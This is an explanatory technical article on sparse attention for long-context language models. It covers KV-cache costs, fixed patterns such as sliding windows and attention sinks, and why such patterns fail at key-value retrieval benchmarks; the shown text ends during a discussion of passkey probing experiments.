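# Sparse attention for long-context language models, and why it can fail at retrieval

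## How does attention work, and why do long inputs make it expensive?

Sparse attention is a family of techniques that reduce the computation language models need to process long texts. A language model generates text one piece at a time, using an operation called attention to weigh the earlier pieces by relevance before it produces each new one. In standard attention, known as full or dense attention, the model compares every piece with all the pieces before it, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Sparse attention skips most of these comparisons. The simplest methods apply the same rule to every input, such as comparing each piece only with its recent neighbours and the opening of the text. They save a lot of time but can fail when the needed fact is somewhere in the middle. Other methods choose the comparisons based on the input, which takes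 extra computation and can still fail.

The pieces are tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters. Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates a token to about four characters, and 100 tokens to about 60 to 80 English words. By that measure, the largest commercial models of late 2026 accept the length of several novels. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a context window (the most text a model can handle at once) of 1,050,000 tokens. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026) lists the same window for the version that followed in November, with input limited to 922,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists 1 million. Google's Gemini 4 Argon also has a window of about a million tokens, shared between input, reasoning and answer, according to 杨's report for the Chinese news site DoNews, *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* lists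 a window of up to 256K tokens for a model that anyone can download.

These are limits on how much input a model will accept. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, caution that a longer window does not by itself make a model use distant evidence reliably, even with full attention. Long inputs also cost more per token to process. OpenAI's pricing is consistent with this, although prices reflect more than costs. It charges twice the usual rate for input and one and a half times the usual rate for output on any GPT-6 Astra request with more than 272,000 input tokens.

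### Queries, keys and values

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The two main parts of a layer are attention, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then transforms each token's vector separately. The feed-forward computation therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text, and only the attention computation grows faster.

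The form of attention in use today goes back to *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and gets three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. Loosely, the query describes what information would be useful at this position, the key describes what kind of information the token holds, and the value is the content that the token passes on. (Nobody assigns these roles by hand. Training sets the matrices.) Stacking the vectors of all tokens as rows gives the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and attention is

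$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}+C\right)V .$$

The product $QK^\top$ holds the dot product of every query with every key, one row per query. A large dot product means a good match. Dot products tend to get larger as $d$, the number of entries in a key, grows, and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps them in a range where the model can still learn from small differences. The softmax function then raises $e$ to each scaled dot product in a row and divides each result by the row's total, which gives positive weights that sum to 1. Multiplying by $V$ gives each token a weighted average of the values.

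$C$ is the causal mask, which prevents a model from using the token it is supposed to predict. ICLR Blogposts' *Don't Look Up (Every Token)* sets $C_{ij}$ to 0 when token $j$ is at or before token $i$, and to minus infinity when it comes later. Since $e^{-\infty}$ is 0, later tokens get no weight.

For example, the fourth token of a text might have the query $(2, 1, 0, 1)$, with $d=4$. The causal mask lets it attend to four keys, including its own. Each value in this example is a single number to keep the sums short.

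| Token | Key | Dot product | Divided by √4 | $e$ to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.087 | 4 |
| 2 | (2, 1, 0, 1) | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.644 | 10 |
| 3 | (0, 1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.032 | 8 |
| 4 | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.237 | 2 |

The exponentials add up to 31.19, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The output is 0.087 × 4 + 0.644 × 10 + 0.032 × 8 + 0.237 × 2, or about 7.52, most of which comes from token 2.

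A real layer does this several times in parallel, using separate attention heads. Each head has its own queries and weights, so one can track grammatical structure while another retrieves a name. Much of the research on sparse attention uses LLaMA-3-8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. It has 32 layers with 32 query heads each, so it performs 1,024 attention computations for every token.

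### Prefill and decoding

A model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt before it generates any of its answer. The first prompt token is compared with one key, the second with two, and so on, so a prompt of $n$ tokens needs $n(n+1)/2$ comparisons in each head. That number grows roughly with the square of the prompt's length and reaches about 500 billion for 1 million tokens.

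In the decoding stage the model writes its answer, one token per step. Each step brings only one new query per head, and that query needs $n$ comparisons. The keys and values of earlier tokens need no recomputing, and the causal mask is the reason: since no token ever takes in information from later ones, its keys and values stay the same however long the text becomes. The model therefore stores them in memory, in what engineers call the KV cache, and rereads them at every step. (Old queries have no further use, so it does not store those.)

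Decoding sounds like the cheap stage, and in arithmetic it is. But the steps have to run one after another, and *SweetSpot* (2026) notes that for long outputs decoding often takes up most of the total time. The reason lies in how a GPU, the kind of chip that runs these models, spends that time. It can do only so many operations per second, and it can fetch only so many bytes per second from its main memory. Which limit applies depends on how many operations the program performs on each byte it fetches, a ratio known as arithmetic intensity. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) states the rule as

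$$\text{achievable speed}=\min(P_{\text{peak}},\; B\cdot I),$$

with $P_{\text{peak}}$ the chip's peak arithmetic speed, $B$ its memory bandwidth and $I$ the intensity. For the H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU, Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives a peak of 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and a bandwidth of 3.35 trillion bytes per second. Dividing the first by the second gives about 295. A program that does fewer than 295 operations per byte leaves the arithmetic units waiting for data.

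Prefill easily exceeds the 295 operations per byte that the chip needs to stay busy. When the GPU fetches a block of the model's weights, it can apply them to every token in the prompt, and Singh calculates that a prompt of 1,000 tokens already yields around 1,000 operations per byte. In attention, the GPU can likewise use each key it fetches for the queries of all later tokens. Arithmetic speed therefore limits prefill. Each decoding step has only one new query, so the GPU fetches a key, multiplies it with that query, adds up the result and doesn't use the key again until the next step. Singh puts this at 1 operation per byte, so memory traffic limits decoding and faster arithmetic would hardly help.

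When a model serves several requests in a batch, they can share each fetch of its weights, which raises the arithmetic intensity of the computations that use those weights. Attention doesn't get this benefit from batching, because each request has its own text and therefore its own KV cache. A batch of eight requires eight times the arithmetic in attention and eight times the bytes, so the intensity of attention stays the same.

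### What full attention costs

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *MInference 1.0*, timed the prefill of LLaMA-3-8B on one A100, the GPU generation before the H100. Prefill took 6 minutes for a prompt of 300,000 tokens and 30 minutes for 1 million tokens, where attention accounted for over 90% of the time. The time grew fivefold for a 3.3-fold increase in length, well below the elevenfold growth expected if time scaled with the square of length. Timings depend on how well the software uses the chip as well as on the number of operations.

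Counting operations gives attention much the same share. Each comparison takes four operations per dimension: a multiplication and an addition for the dot product, and another pair for the weighted average. LLaMA-3-8B has 128 dimensions per head, so a comparison takes 512 operations. With 500 billion comparisons in each of 1,024 heads, attention takes about 2.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations. The rest of the model needs roughly two operations per parameter per token, which for 8 billion parameters and 1 million tokens is 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Attention therefore makes up 94% of the arithmetic. For a prompt of 8,000 tokens, it makes up 12%, and the two parts are equal at around 61,000 tokens.

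For decoding, the figure that matters is the size of the KV cache. Singh gives it as

$$\text{bytes}=2\times L\times n_{kv}\times d\times s\times w,$$

where the 2 stands for keys and values, $L$ is the number of layers, $n_{kv}$ the number of key-value heads in each layer, $d$ the dimension of a head, $s$ the number of tokens and $w$ the bytes per number. LLaMA-3-8B has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads and dimension 128, and 16-bit numbers take 2 bytes. That is 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB, for every token of text. At 131,072 tokens the cache fills 16 GiB, slightly more than the model's own weights.

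An H100 needs about 5 milliseconds at full bandwidth to read a cache of that size, and it must do this for every token it generates. Attention's arithmetic on that data would take 0.07 milliseconds at peak speed. The caches for five such conversations would also fill the H100's 80 GB of memory, leaving no room for the model itself.

The 8 in that formula already reflects a large saving from grouped-query attention (GQA). LLaMA-3-8B has 32 query heads per layer but only 8 sets of keys and values, each shared by four query heads. This sharing cuts the cache to a quarter of its size and raises the intensity of decoding from 1 operation per byte to 4, still far below 295. In Singh's comparison, the older LLaMA-2-13B, which has no sharing, stores 0.82 MB per token, while the much larger LLaMA-3-70B stores 0.33 MB. DeepSeek-V2 reduces this further, to 0.07 MB, by compressing its keys and values.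 In all of these models, the cache still doubles when the text doubles. A single sequence of 1 million tokens in LLaMA-3-70B takes 328 GB, more than four H100s can hold.

### Why faster exact attention is not enough

Better software has already solved one problem with long inputs, the need to store the full attention matrix in memory. For 131,072 tokens, the matrix for a single head in a single layer has 17 billion entries, or 32 GiB at 16 bits per entry. A straightforward program writes that matrix to memory, reads it back to apply the softmax, and reads it again to multiply by the values. FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, never writes the full matrix to memory.

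It relies on the fact that a GPU has a small amount of very fast memory on the chip itself, next to the arithmetic units. GPU programs for attention work in tiles, as *PackInfer* (2026) describes, moving data between the large main memory and this fast one. FlashAttention loads a tile of keys and values, computes their scores, and keeps only running totals for each query. In the worked example it could take tokens 1 and 2 first. Their exponentials sum to 22.80, and their values, each multiplied by its exponential, sum to 211.73. Tokens 3 and 4 then add 8.39 and 22.78. Dividing the second total by the first, 234.51 by 31.19, gives 7.52, exactly the answer from before. (The real algorithm also tracks the largest score so far and rescales as it goes, to keep the exponentials from overflowing.)

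FlashAttention gives the same result as standard attention because it still computes every dot product, except that it can skip tiles containing only future positions, which the causal mask would set to zero anyway. Skipping them halves the work, but the work still grows with the square of the length. During prefill, FlashAttention can therefore bring attention close to the speed of the chip's arithmetic, but no further. There is even less to gain in decoding, because an exact method has to read the whole cache of keys and values at least once per step.

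### Sparse attention as a mask

To go below these costs a model has to leave comparisons out. Nawrot, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Sparse Frontier*, define sparse attention in this way, as computing only a subset of the interactions between queries and keys. Jiang and colleagues write the choice as a second mask $M$, a matrix of zeros and ones with a 1 wherever a query may attend to a token:

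$$A(M)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}-c\,(1-M)\right),$$

with $c$ a large constant such as 100,000. Where $M$ is 1 the score stays as it was. Where $M$ is 0 the score drops so far that its weight is practically zero. The formula describes the result and not the procedure, since a program that computed all the scores and then subtracted 100,000 from most of them would save nothing. The savings come from never computing the masked scores during prefill, and never fetching the masked keys and values during decoding.

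The attention budget is the number or share of earlier tokens that a query may attend to, and sparsity is the share it skips. In Nawrot and colleagues' terms, a sparsity of 0.9 is a budget of one tenth. Neither number measures how well the tokens were chosen. Researchers measure that with attention recall, the share of full attention's total weight that falls on the tokens the method keeps.

Suppose the query in the worked example may attend to only two of its four tokens, so the budget and the sparsity are both one half. Keeping tokens 2 and 4 gives a recall of 0.644 + 0.237, or 0.88. The softmax now runs over two scores instead of four, so their weights rise to 0.73 and 0.27, and the output is 7.85, compared with 7.52 under full attention. Keeping the two most recent tokens, 3 and 4, takes the same amount of computation, but the recall is 0.27 and the output is 2.72. The mask has removed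 token 2, which had the largest weight, and the softmax has spread that weight over the two remaining tokens, so the weights alone don't show that anything is missing.

Recall is useful but incomplete because it ignores the values. As an extreme example, if token 3 had a value of 1,000 instead of 8, its weight of 0.032 would add 32 to the output, and a method with a recall of 0.88 would miss nearly all of the answer. When Jiang and colleagues search for the best sparse pattern for each head, they account for the values by comparing the outputs of attention and not only the weights.

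A given sparsity saves more time when attention makes up a larger share of the total, as Nawrot and colleagues point out. By the count above, skipping 90% of the comparisons in LLaMA-3-8B would cut the arithmetic of a 1-million-token prefill by a factor of more than six, but that of an 8,000-token prefill by only about a tenth. In decoding, reading only a tenth of the cache would reduce the data read per step from 16 GiB to 1.6 GiB, but the cache would take up just as much memory unless the model also deleted the entries it skipped.

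This leaves out the time it takes to choose which tokens to attend to. Finding that tokens 2 and 4 had the largest weights took all four dot products, which is the work sparse attention is supposed to avoid. Jiang and colleagues therefore try to minimize the total time for working out the mask and doing the sparse computation, while keeping the weights close to those of full attention. Working out the mask takes no time if it is the same for every input, for example a sliding window of recent tokens plus the first few tokens of the text.

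## What do fixed attention patterns keep, and what do they save?

A fixed pattern sets in advance which positions each token may attend to, regardless of what the tokens are. For example, token 5,000 might attend only to the first four tokens of the text and the 1,000 most recent ones. Tan and colleagues sort such patterns by when developers introduce them. Developers can train a model with the pattern, so that its parameters adapt to the missing comparisons, or impose the pattern on a finished model trained with full attention. The best-known patterns of 2019 and 2020 were used during training. StreamingLLM and LM-Infinite, both from 2023, work on finished models, where leaving out the wrong few tokens can ruin the output.

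### Strides, windows and global tokens

Child, Gray and colleagues built the Sparse Transformer at OpenAI (*Generating Long Sequences with Sparse Transformers*, 2019). It divides the work between two kinds of attention head. In its strided pattern, one kind attends to the previous $l$ positions and the other to every $l$-th position before the query. With $l$ close to the square root of the text's length $n$, each head attends to roughly $\sqrt{n}$ positions, and the total work grows with $n\sqrt{n}$ instead of $n^2$. Every earlier token can still influence the query in two steps, because each of the widely spaced positions already contains information from the $l$ positions before it.

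This suits images because, if $l$ is the width of a row, the $l$-th position back is the pixel directly above. Text has no rows, so Child and colleagues use another pattern for it, which divides the text into blocks of $l$ positions. One head attends to the current block, and the other attends to the last $c$ positions of every earlier block. The model therefore has to learn to summarize each block in those last few positions.

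They tested both patterns on Wikipedia text, with a context of 12,288 bytes, and measured the bits per byte needed to encode the text using the model's predictions (lower is better). Full attention scored 1.00, the block pattern 0.99 and the strided pattern 1.13. On small photographs the strided pattern did best, at 2.80 against 2.82 for full attention. With the settings for text, $l=128$ and $c=32$, a query attended to about a quarter of the available keys on average. A training step still took 42% as long as with full attention, because the rest of the network has to run either way.

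*Longformer* (Beltagy, Peters and Cohan, 2020) uses a sliding window as its basic attention pattern. Its main version processes a whole document at once instead of generating text, so a window of $w$ tokens extends $w/2$ to each side. For a text of $n$ tokens, the computation is proportional to $n \times w$. A dilated window leaves regular gaps between the keys, so the same number of keys covers a longer stretch. Longformer also has a few global tokens, which attend to the entire text and to which every other token attends. For question answering, these are the tokens of the question. Someone has to choose the global tokens for each task, which works only if it is clear beforehand which tokens will matter.

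BigBird adds random keys to the window and the global tokens. The pattern is still fixed, as *Efficient Transformers* (2020) notes, because the random choice doesn't depend on the content. In *Big Bird*, Zaheer, Guruganesh and colleagues (2020) took the idea from graph theory, where a few random links are enough to create short paths between any two points of a large network. They tested the parts on SQuAD, a question-answering test, using texts of 512 tokens. Full attention scored 88.5, random keys alone 83.0, a window alone 76.4, and random keys with a window 85.1. They added global tokens because the combination still scored below full attention.

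*Big Bird: Transformers for Longer Sequences* proves that a suitable network can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences if its attention pattern connects one global token to all others. It also proves that some tasks need many more layers with sparse attention. One layer of full attention can find, for each of $n$ vectors, the vector farthest from it. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, any pattern whose number of comparisons grows roughly in proportion to $n$ needs close to $n$ layers to do this.

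### A window plus the first tokens

The simplest pattern for a chatbot that generates text from left to right would be to attend only to a window of recent tokens. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, tried this on Meta's Llama-2-13B, using a book of 65,000 tokens and a KV cache with room for 1,024. They measured perplexity, which expresses how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 5 corresponds to a choice among five equally likely tokens. With the window alone, perplexity was 5,158. When they replaced four of the recent tokens in the cache with the first four tokens of the book, it fell to 5.40.

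StreamingLLM, their method, is this combination of a few first tokens and a rolling window. A second experiment, on 400,000 tokens from a collection of books, varied the number of first tokens while holding the total at 4,096 for Llama-2-7B and 2,048 for the other models:

| First tokens kept | Llama-2-7B | MPT-7B | Pythia-12B | Falcon-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,359.95 | 460.29 | 21.62 | 17.90 |
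| 1 | 11.88 | 14.99 | 11.95 | 12.12 |
| 2 | 10.51 | 15.00 | 12.09 | 12.12 |
| 4 | 9.59 | 14.99 | 12.09 | 12.12 |
| 8 | 9.54 | 14.98 | 12.02 | 12.12 |

A bare window damages some models far more than others. Xiao and colleagues recommend keeping the first four tokens, although in these figures only Llama-2 gains noticeably from more than one. They suspect that models spread this role over several tokens when their training texts have no consistent first token. Llama-2's developers inserted a start marker before cutting the text into training chunks, so most chunks still began with an arbitrary token. To test their explanation, Xiao and colleagues trained small models with 160 million parameters. When every training text began with the same dedicated token, keeping that one token was enough.

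*LM-Infinite* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses nearly the same pattern as StreamingLLM. Its window is as long as the model's training texts, and it keeps between 5 and 100 first tokens, with little difference in results across that range. Both methods also have to handle first tokens that end up millions of positions behind the query, much farther than any distance in the model's training. LM-Infinite caps the distance at the training length. StreamingLLM numbers tokens by their position in the cache instead of in the text. For example, if the cache holds tokens 0 to 3 and 6 to 8 while the model processes token 9, these eight tokens are given positions 0 to 7.

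With these adjustments, StreamingLLM kept perplexity stable over 4 million tokens, and LM-Infinite ran on texts of up to 200 million tokens. StreamingLLM was up to 22.2 times as fast per token as its main baseline, which recomputes the whole window for every new token. That figure is not a speedup over full attention. Han and colleagues report that LM-Infinite decodes 2.7 times as fast as the original model and uses 7.5 times less memory.

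These methods do not give the model a memory of 4 million tokens. Xiao and colleagues say explicitly that StreamingLLM does not lengthen the context window or improve the model's use of long texts. Their question-answering test is consistent with this limit, since each answer appeared 20 lines before its question. For tasks that depend on the middle of the text, Han and colleagues offer an option that restores attention to the five middle tokens with the highest scores. This option is not a fixed pattern, because the tokens it selects depend on the input.

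### Attention sinks

The content of the first tokens has little to do with their importance. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the four tokens in the Llama-2-13B experiment with line breaks, perplexity was still only 5.60. Their explanation is that a head may have no useful information to retrieve for a given token, but its softmax weights must still sum to 1. Training therefore tends to produce heads that put the unneeded weight on a token where it does little harm. The first token is convenient because every later token can attend to it. They call such a token an attention sink, and they found one in every layer of Llama-2-7B above the lowest two.

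A small example shows what happens when the sink disappears. Four recent tokens each have a score of 0 and a value of 10, and the sink has a score of 5 and a value of 0. The exponentials are 1 for each recent token and 148.4 for the sink, for a total of 152.4. The sink gets 97% of the weight, and the output is 40 / 152.4, or 0.26. An output this close to zero is right when the head has nothing to retrieve. Once the window moves past the sink, the denominator drops to 4 and each recent token gets a weight of 0.25. The output jumps to 10, about 38 times as large, although the remaining scores haven't changed. When this happens in many heads at once, every layer passes on vectors unlike those the next layer received in training.

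Sinks can take up much of the total attention weight. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites measurements by Qiu and colleagues on a 15-billion-parameter model, where the first token drew 46.7% of the attention on average and 83% in one layer. Attention recall is therefore a misleading measure for fixed patterns, because keeping only the first token in that model would give a recall of nearly one half while preserving almost none of the text.

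Han and colleagues attribute the breakdown to the loss of the first tokens' values, whereas the softmax account attributes it to the loss of their share of the denominator. They plotted the vectors that leave the second layer of Llama-2 and found that those of roughly the first 25 tokens lay far from all the others. They argue that without the first tokens, the average that attention computes can no longer reach the region where those tokens' values lie. Both effects could well be at work, since deleting a token removes both its value and its share of the denominator.

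A proof has since supported the idea that sinks let a head do nothing. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) considers a task in which a model must output the average of the earlier tokens when a trigger appears, and zero everywhere else. Any one-layer softmax model that gets close to perfect on this task must put nearly all its weight on a sink whenever there is no trigger. For deeper models, the proof shows only that at least one layer must form a sink at some position. Replacing softmax with ReLU attention, whose weights need not sum to 1, removed the sinks without changing accuracy. Although the task is artificial, it isolates softmax's sum-to-1 requirement well as the cause of the sinks.

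Other researchers have asked whether sinks are useful. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) attributes them to the causal mask, which prevents the first token from taking in information from any other, and suggests that they may slow over-smoothing, the tendency of token vectors to become alike as layers mix them. *BOS Summary* (2026) lists a similar proposal, along with research linking sinks to a few extremely large entries in the model's vectors. It also mentions evidence that a sink can hold global information about the input. Rizwan and colleagues note that the size of the attention weights can't show whether a sink is an empty slot or a store of information, since both would draw the same attention.

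Newer models have a direct way to withhold attention. DeepSeek (2026) gives each head $h$ of its DeepSeek-V4 models a learned number $z'_h$ and adds its exponential to the denominator:

$$s_{h,i,j}=\frac{e^{z_{h,i,j}}}{\sum_k e^{z_{h,i,k}}+e^{z'_h}} .$$

Here $z_{h,i,j}$ is the score between query $i$ and key $j$, and $s_{h,i,j}$ is the resulting weight. The weights on real tokens can now sum to anything between 0 and 1. In the small example, $z'_h=5$ would give the same output of 0.26 without a sink token, and a sliding window could not drop it. DeepSeek credits the technique to Xiao and colleagues and to OpenAI, whose open gpt-oss models of 2025 have the same kind of term. Learning $z'_h$ seems to matter. When Xiao and colleagues added a constant 1 to the denominator instead, their small model still needed a real first token, with a perplexity of 29,214 without one and 19.90 with one.

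Another remedy is a gate, a learned factor that scales down a head's output when that output isn't useful. Qiu and colleagues found that gates cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce the effect, but their models had only about a million parameters.

### The savings

Jiang and colleagues use 1,000 first tokens and a window of 4,000 as their standard setting for this pattern. A query at position 128,000 then reads 5,000 keys, or 3.9% of those available. The saving over a whole prompt is smaller, because early queries have few tokens to skip, and smaller again once the count includes the parts of the model outside attention. For LLaMA-3-8B, with the operation counts from the previous section, the pattern leaves these shares of the original work:

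| Prompt length | Keys read by the last query | Comparisons during prefill | All arithmetic during prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 63% | 86% | 98% |
| 128,000 | 3.9% | 7.7% | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 6.7% |

The pattern saves almost no arithmetic on short prompts, but at 1 million tokens it cuts the arithmetic by a factor of 15. During decoding, each step at position 128,000 reads 0.6 GiB of keys and values instead of 15.6 GiB. On an H100 at full memory bandwidth, that read takes 0.2 milliseconds instead of 5.

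The cache can also stop growing. Once a token has left the window, no later query will read it, so the program can delete its keys and values, and the cache stays at 5,000 entries however long the conversation lasts. Without these deletions, LLaMA-3-8B would need about 524 GB of cache for a stream of 4 million tokens. The cache stays this small only if every layer uses the pattern, and many current models keep full attention in some layers.

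Not every fixed pattern has this advantage. In the Sparse Transformer's strided pattern, the token at position $j$ is attended to again from positions $j+l$, $j+2l$ and so on, so the program can never delete it from the cache. In the block pattern, the program can delete most of each finished block but must keep the last $c$ positions, so the cache still grows, but more slowly.

Fixed patterns are good at turning fewer operations into less running time. They need no selection step, and Jiang and colleagues list their GPU running time as low. The keys in a window lie next to each other in memory, and neighbouring queries have almost the same window, so a GPU can fetch a tile of keys once and use it for many queries during prefill. Scattered positions would prevent this reuse, so designers arrange even the less regular patterns in blocks. Child and colleagues reorder the matrix so that strided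 positions become neighbours, and Zaheer and colleagues pick random blocks of keys instead of single keys.

Computing only the scores in a fixed attention pattern still takes special software. When Beltagy and colleagues built Longformer, the standard libraries had no operation for multiplying only a diagonal band of a matrix. A simple loop was too slow to use, so they had to write their own GPU program.

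### How far a window reaches through many layers

A window limits how far back a token can attend in one layer, but stacking layers extends that reach. In the first layer, a token takes in information from up to $w$ positions back. In the second, it can attend to a token $w$ positions back whose vector already contains information from another $w$ positions back. After $L$ layers, information can in principle have travelled about $L \times w$ positions. With 32 layers and a window of 4,000, that is 128,000 tokens, though each layer averages the information with that from other tokens, so some of it may be lost along the way.

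Dilation extends the reach to $L \times d \times w$, where $d$ is the spacing between keys, but it can miss some tokens entirely. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *PowerAttention* that if every layer attends only to every second position, each hop covers an even distance, and so does any series of hops. Half of the earlier tokens are then unreachable at any depth. Longformer's text-generating version avoids this because only two heads in its upper layers use dilation.

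Chen and colleagues propose a fixed pattern that reaches farther for the same number of keys. Each token attends to a small window, the first tokens, and positions at distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Any distance is a sum of such numbers (13 is 8 + 4 + 1), so information can cross $n$ positions in at most about $\log_2 n$ hops. They apply the pattern to blocks of 256 tokens instead of single tokens. In their tests on Qwen2-7B, a model from Alibaba, the distance information travelled grew with each layer roughly as the theory predicts, linearly for a plain window and exponentially for the new pattern.

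### Why perplexity stays low

A pattern that discards 96% of the text generally does little harm to predictions, because the next token usually depends on text close by: the rest of a word, the grammar of the sentence, the topic of the paragraph. When Child and colleagues raised the minimum context of their Wikipedia model from 6,144 to 12,160 bytes, the score improved from 0.9952 to 0.9908 bits per byte. They read the steady improvement as a sign that the model uses distant text, which is fair, but the gain is less than half a percent. Under StreamingLLM, Llama-2-7B even had a slightly worse perplexity with a cache of 4,096 tokens (9.59) than with one of 2,048 (9.08).

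Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B further to adapt it to a pattern of 256 first tokens and a window of 2,304, then compared it with full attention on books. At 4,000 tokens, perplexity was 9.94, compared with 9.77 for full attention. At 32,000 tokens, it was 9.97, compared with 9.42. Full attention improved as more of the book became available, but the fixed pattern did not, even though its stacked windows could in principle reach back to the beginning. The difference at 32,000 tokens is only about 6%, and someone who looked at perplexity alone might well accept it for the savings.

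Perplexity hides rare failures because it averages over all tokens. Suppose one token in 1,000 depends on a distant fact, and losing the fact lowers the probability of the right token from 0.9 to 0.0001. The average loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, rises by $\ln(9{,}000)/1{,}000$, or about 0.009. A perplexity of 9.42 would become 9.51, even though the model now gets almost all of those tokens wrong.

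## Why do fixed patterns fail at key-value retrieval?

Key-value retrieval is a test made up almost entirely of the rare cases that perplexity averages away. The model reads a long list of random keys, each paired with a random value, and then has to return the value for one of them. A miniature list looks like this:

```
{"4f2a": "9c1e", "b7d0": "13f8", "e61c": "a05b", "08c9": "77d2"}
```

The question after the list names one key, say b7d0, and the right answer is 13f8. Grammar and general knowledge don't help, because the value has nothing to do with its key or with the neighbouring pairs. (The keys and values of the list are ordinary text, and have no connection with the key and value vectors in attention.)

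The key-value retrieval task comes from a 2023 paper, *Lost in the Middle*. *∞Bench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), usually called InfiniteBench, adopted it with 500 examples averaging 121,100 input tokens. The keys and values are 36-character identifiers such as 30eea139-b6dd-43fc-bc5d-0d3d17980229, and a value takes about 23 tokens. A similar test in *SCBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) has 2,500 pairs in 125,000 tokens, or 50 tokens per pair. At that rate, the average InfiniteBench list has about 2,400 pairs.

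InfiniteBench also has two easier retrieval tests of about the same length. In one, the model has to find a five-digit passkey placed at one of 59 evenly spaced positions in irrelevant text. In the other, it has to find a ten-digit number with repeated digits. In early 2024, GPT-4 found every passkey and every number but only 89% of the values in the key-value test. YaRN-Mistral, an open model with 7 billion parameters, found 93% of the passkeys and none of the values. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the right pair having exactly the same format as the wrong ones.

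### How full attention finds the value

The likely mechanism is the induction head, a kind of attention head that Catherine Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. It finds an earlier place in the text that matches the current one and copies what came next. In simplified form, and treating each short string as one token, it would work like this in the miniature list:

1. In a lower layer, each token takes in information from the tokens just before it. The vector for 13f8 now contains a trace of b7d0.
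2. In a higher layer, the last token of the prompt produces a query that amounts to "the token that follows b7d0". Its dot product with the key vector of 13f8 is large, so most of the attention weight goes there.
3. The value vector at that position passes on the content of the token, and the model writes 13f8.

With a real identifier, the model repeats this lookup about 23 times, moving one token further each time. The right token has to score far higher than the others. If the 121,000 other tokens all scored 0, it would need a score of about 11.7 to get half of the attention weight.

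Step 1 requires attention only to the previous few dozen tokens, which any reasonable window covers, but step 2 can require attention to any position in the list.

### Why a window loses the pair

If the mask keeps the first 1,000 tokens and a window of the most recent 4,000, the last query can attend to about 100 of the 2,400 pairs. If the question names any other pair, the mask excludes it. The model still produces an answer, which can look normal.

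Stacked layers might still pass information about the pair forward, since 32 of them together reach back 128,000 tokens, just enough to cover the whole list. But the question comes after the list, so when the model processes a pair in the middle, nothing in the text so far indicates whether that pair will be needed. To be sure that the right pair reaches the end, the tokens in between would have to carry information about every pair. Full attention avoids this because the original key and value vectors stay available until the model reaches the question.

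The tokens in the window have enough raw storage for the whole list. Each identifier has 122 random bits, so 2,400 pairs take up about 73 kilobytes, while the vectors of 4,000 tokens in one layer of LLaMA-3-8B take up 33 megabytes. But attention passes on weighted averages, which can lose the original values. With equal weights, 7 and 3 average to 5, and so do 6 and 4. Real vectors have thousands of entries and can hold several things at once, but every further step mixes in more pairs. Training with full attention also did not require the model to learn to pack thousands of random strings into a moving window.

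This part of the argument is an inference from how attention works, and it could be tested by putting the question before the list. The question would then be among the first tokens, which the pattern always keeps. Each later token could compare its own pair with the question, and the model would have to carry only the matching pair forward.

### Relaying a passkey

A passkey prompt is close to that arrangement. In both InfiniteBench and the passkey experiments below, the prompt opens with a statement that important information is hidden in irrelevant text. The filler is easy to recognize, and there is only one item to remember. Li and colleagues similarly distinguish compressible inputs, such as repetitive filler with one odd sentence, from incompressible ones, such as random pairs. A method that keeps little of the text can do well on compressible inputs and still fail on incompressible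 ones.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on passkey retrieval with each of several fixed patterns, lengthening the texts from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens in stages. With the plain window of 2,304 tokens, the model's 28 layers should have given it a reach of 64,512 tokens. It did well on texts of up to 12,000 tokens but much worse at 16,000, and at 32,000 it could not retrieve passkeys from the first half of the text. The researchers estimate that the information fades to almost nothing after about six layers, which for this window is a distance of 13,824 tokens.

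Patterns that cover the text in fewer steps did better at retrieving passkeys. A strided pattern and PowerAttention, the paper's own power-of-two pattern, can reach any of the 32,000 tokens within six layers, and both retrieved passkeys at that length. PowerAttention did better at 64,000 tokens. Dilated attention, which cannot reach some positions, found only about half of the passkeys at every length.

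They also tested where in the model the passkey could be detected. They used 1,200 texts of 16,000 tokens, each with one of six fruit names as the passkey, placed a tenth of the way through. They divided each text into 64 blocks and trained a simple classifier for every block in every layer, 1,792 in all, to identify the fruit from the model's vectors. Random guessing would be right 17% of the time. With the plain window, the region where the classifiers succeeded moved forward steadily from layer to layer, and with PowerAttention it moved in jumps. Even with full attention it spread gradually, although any later token could have attended to the passkey directly.

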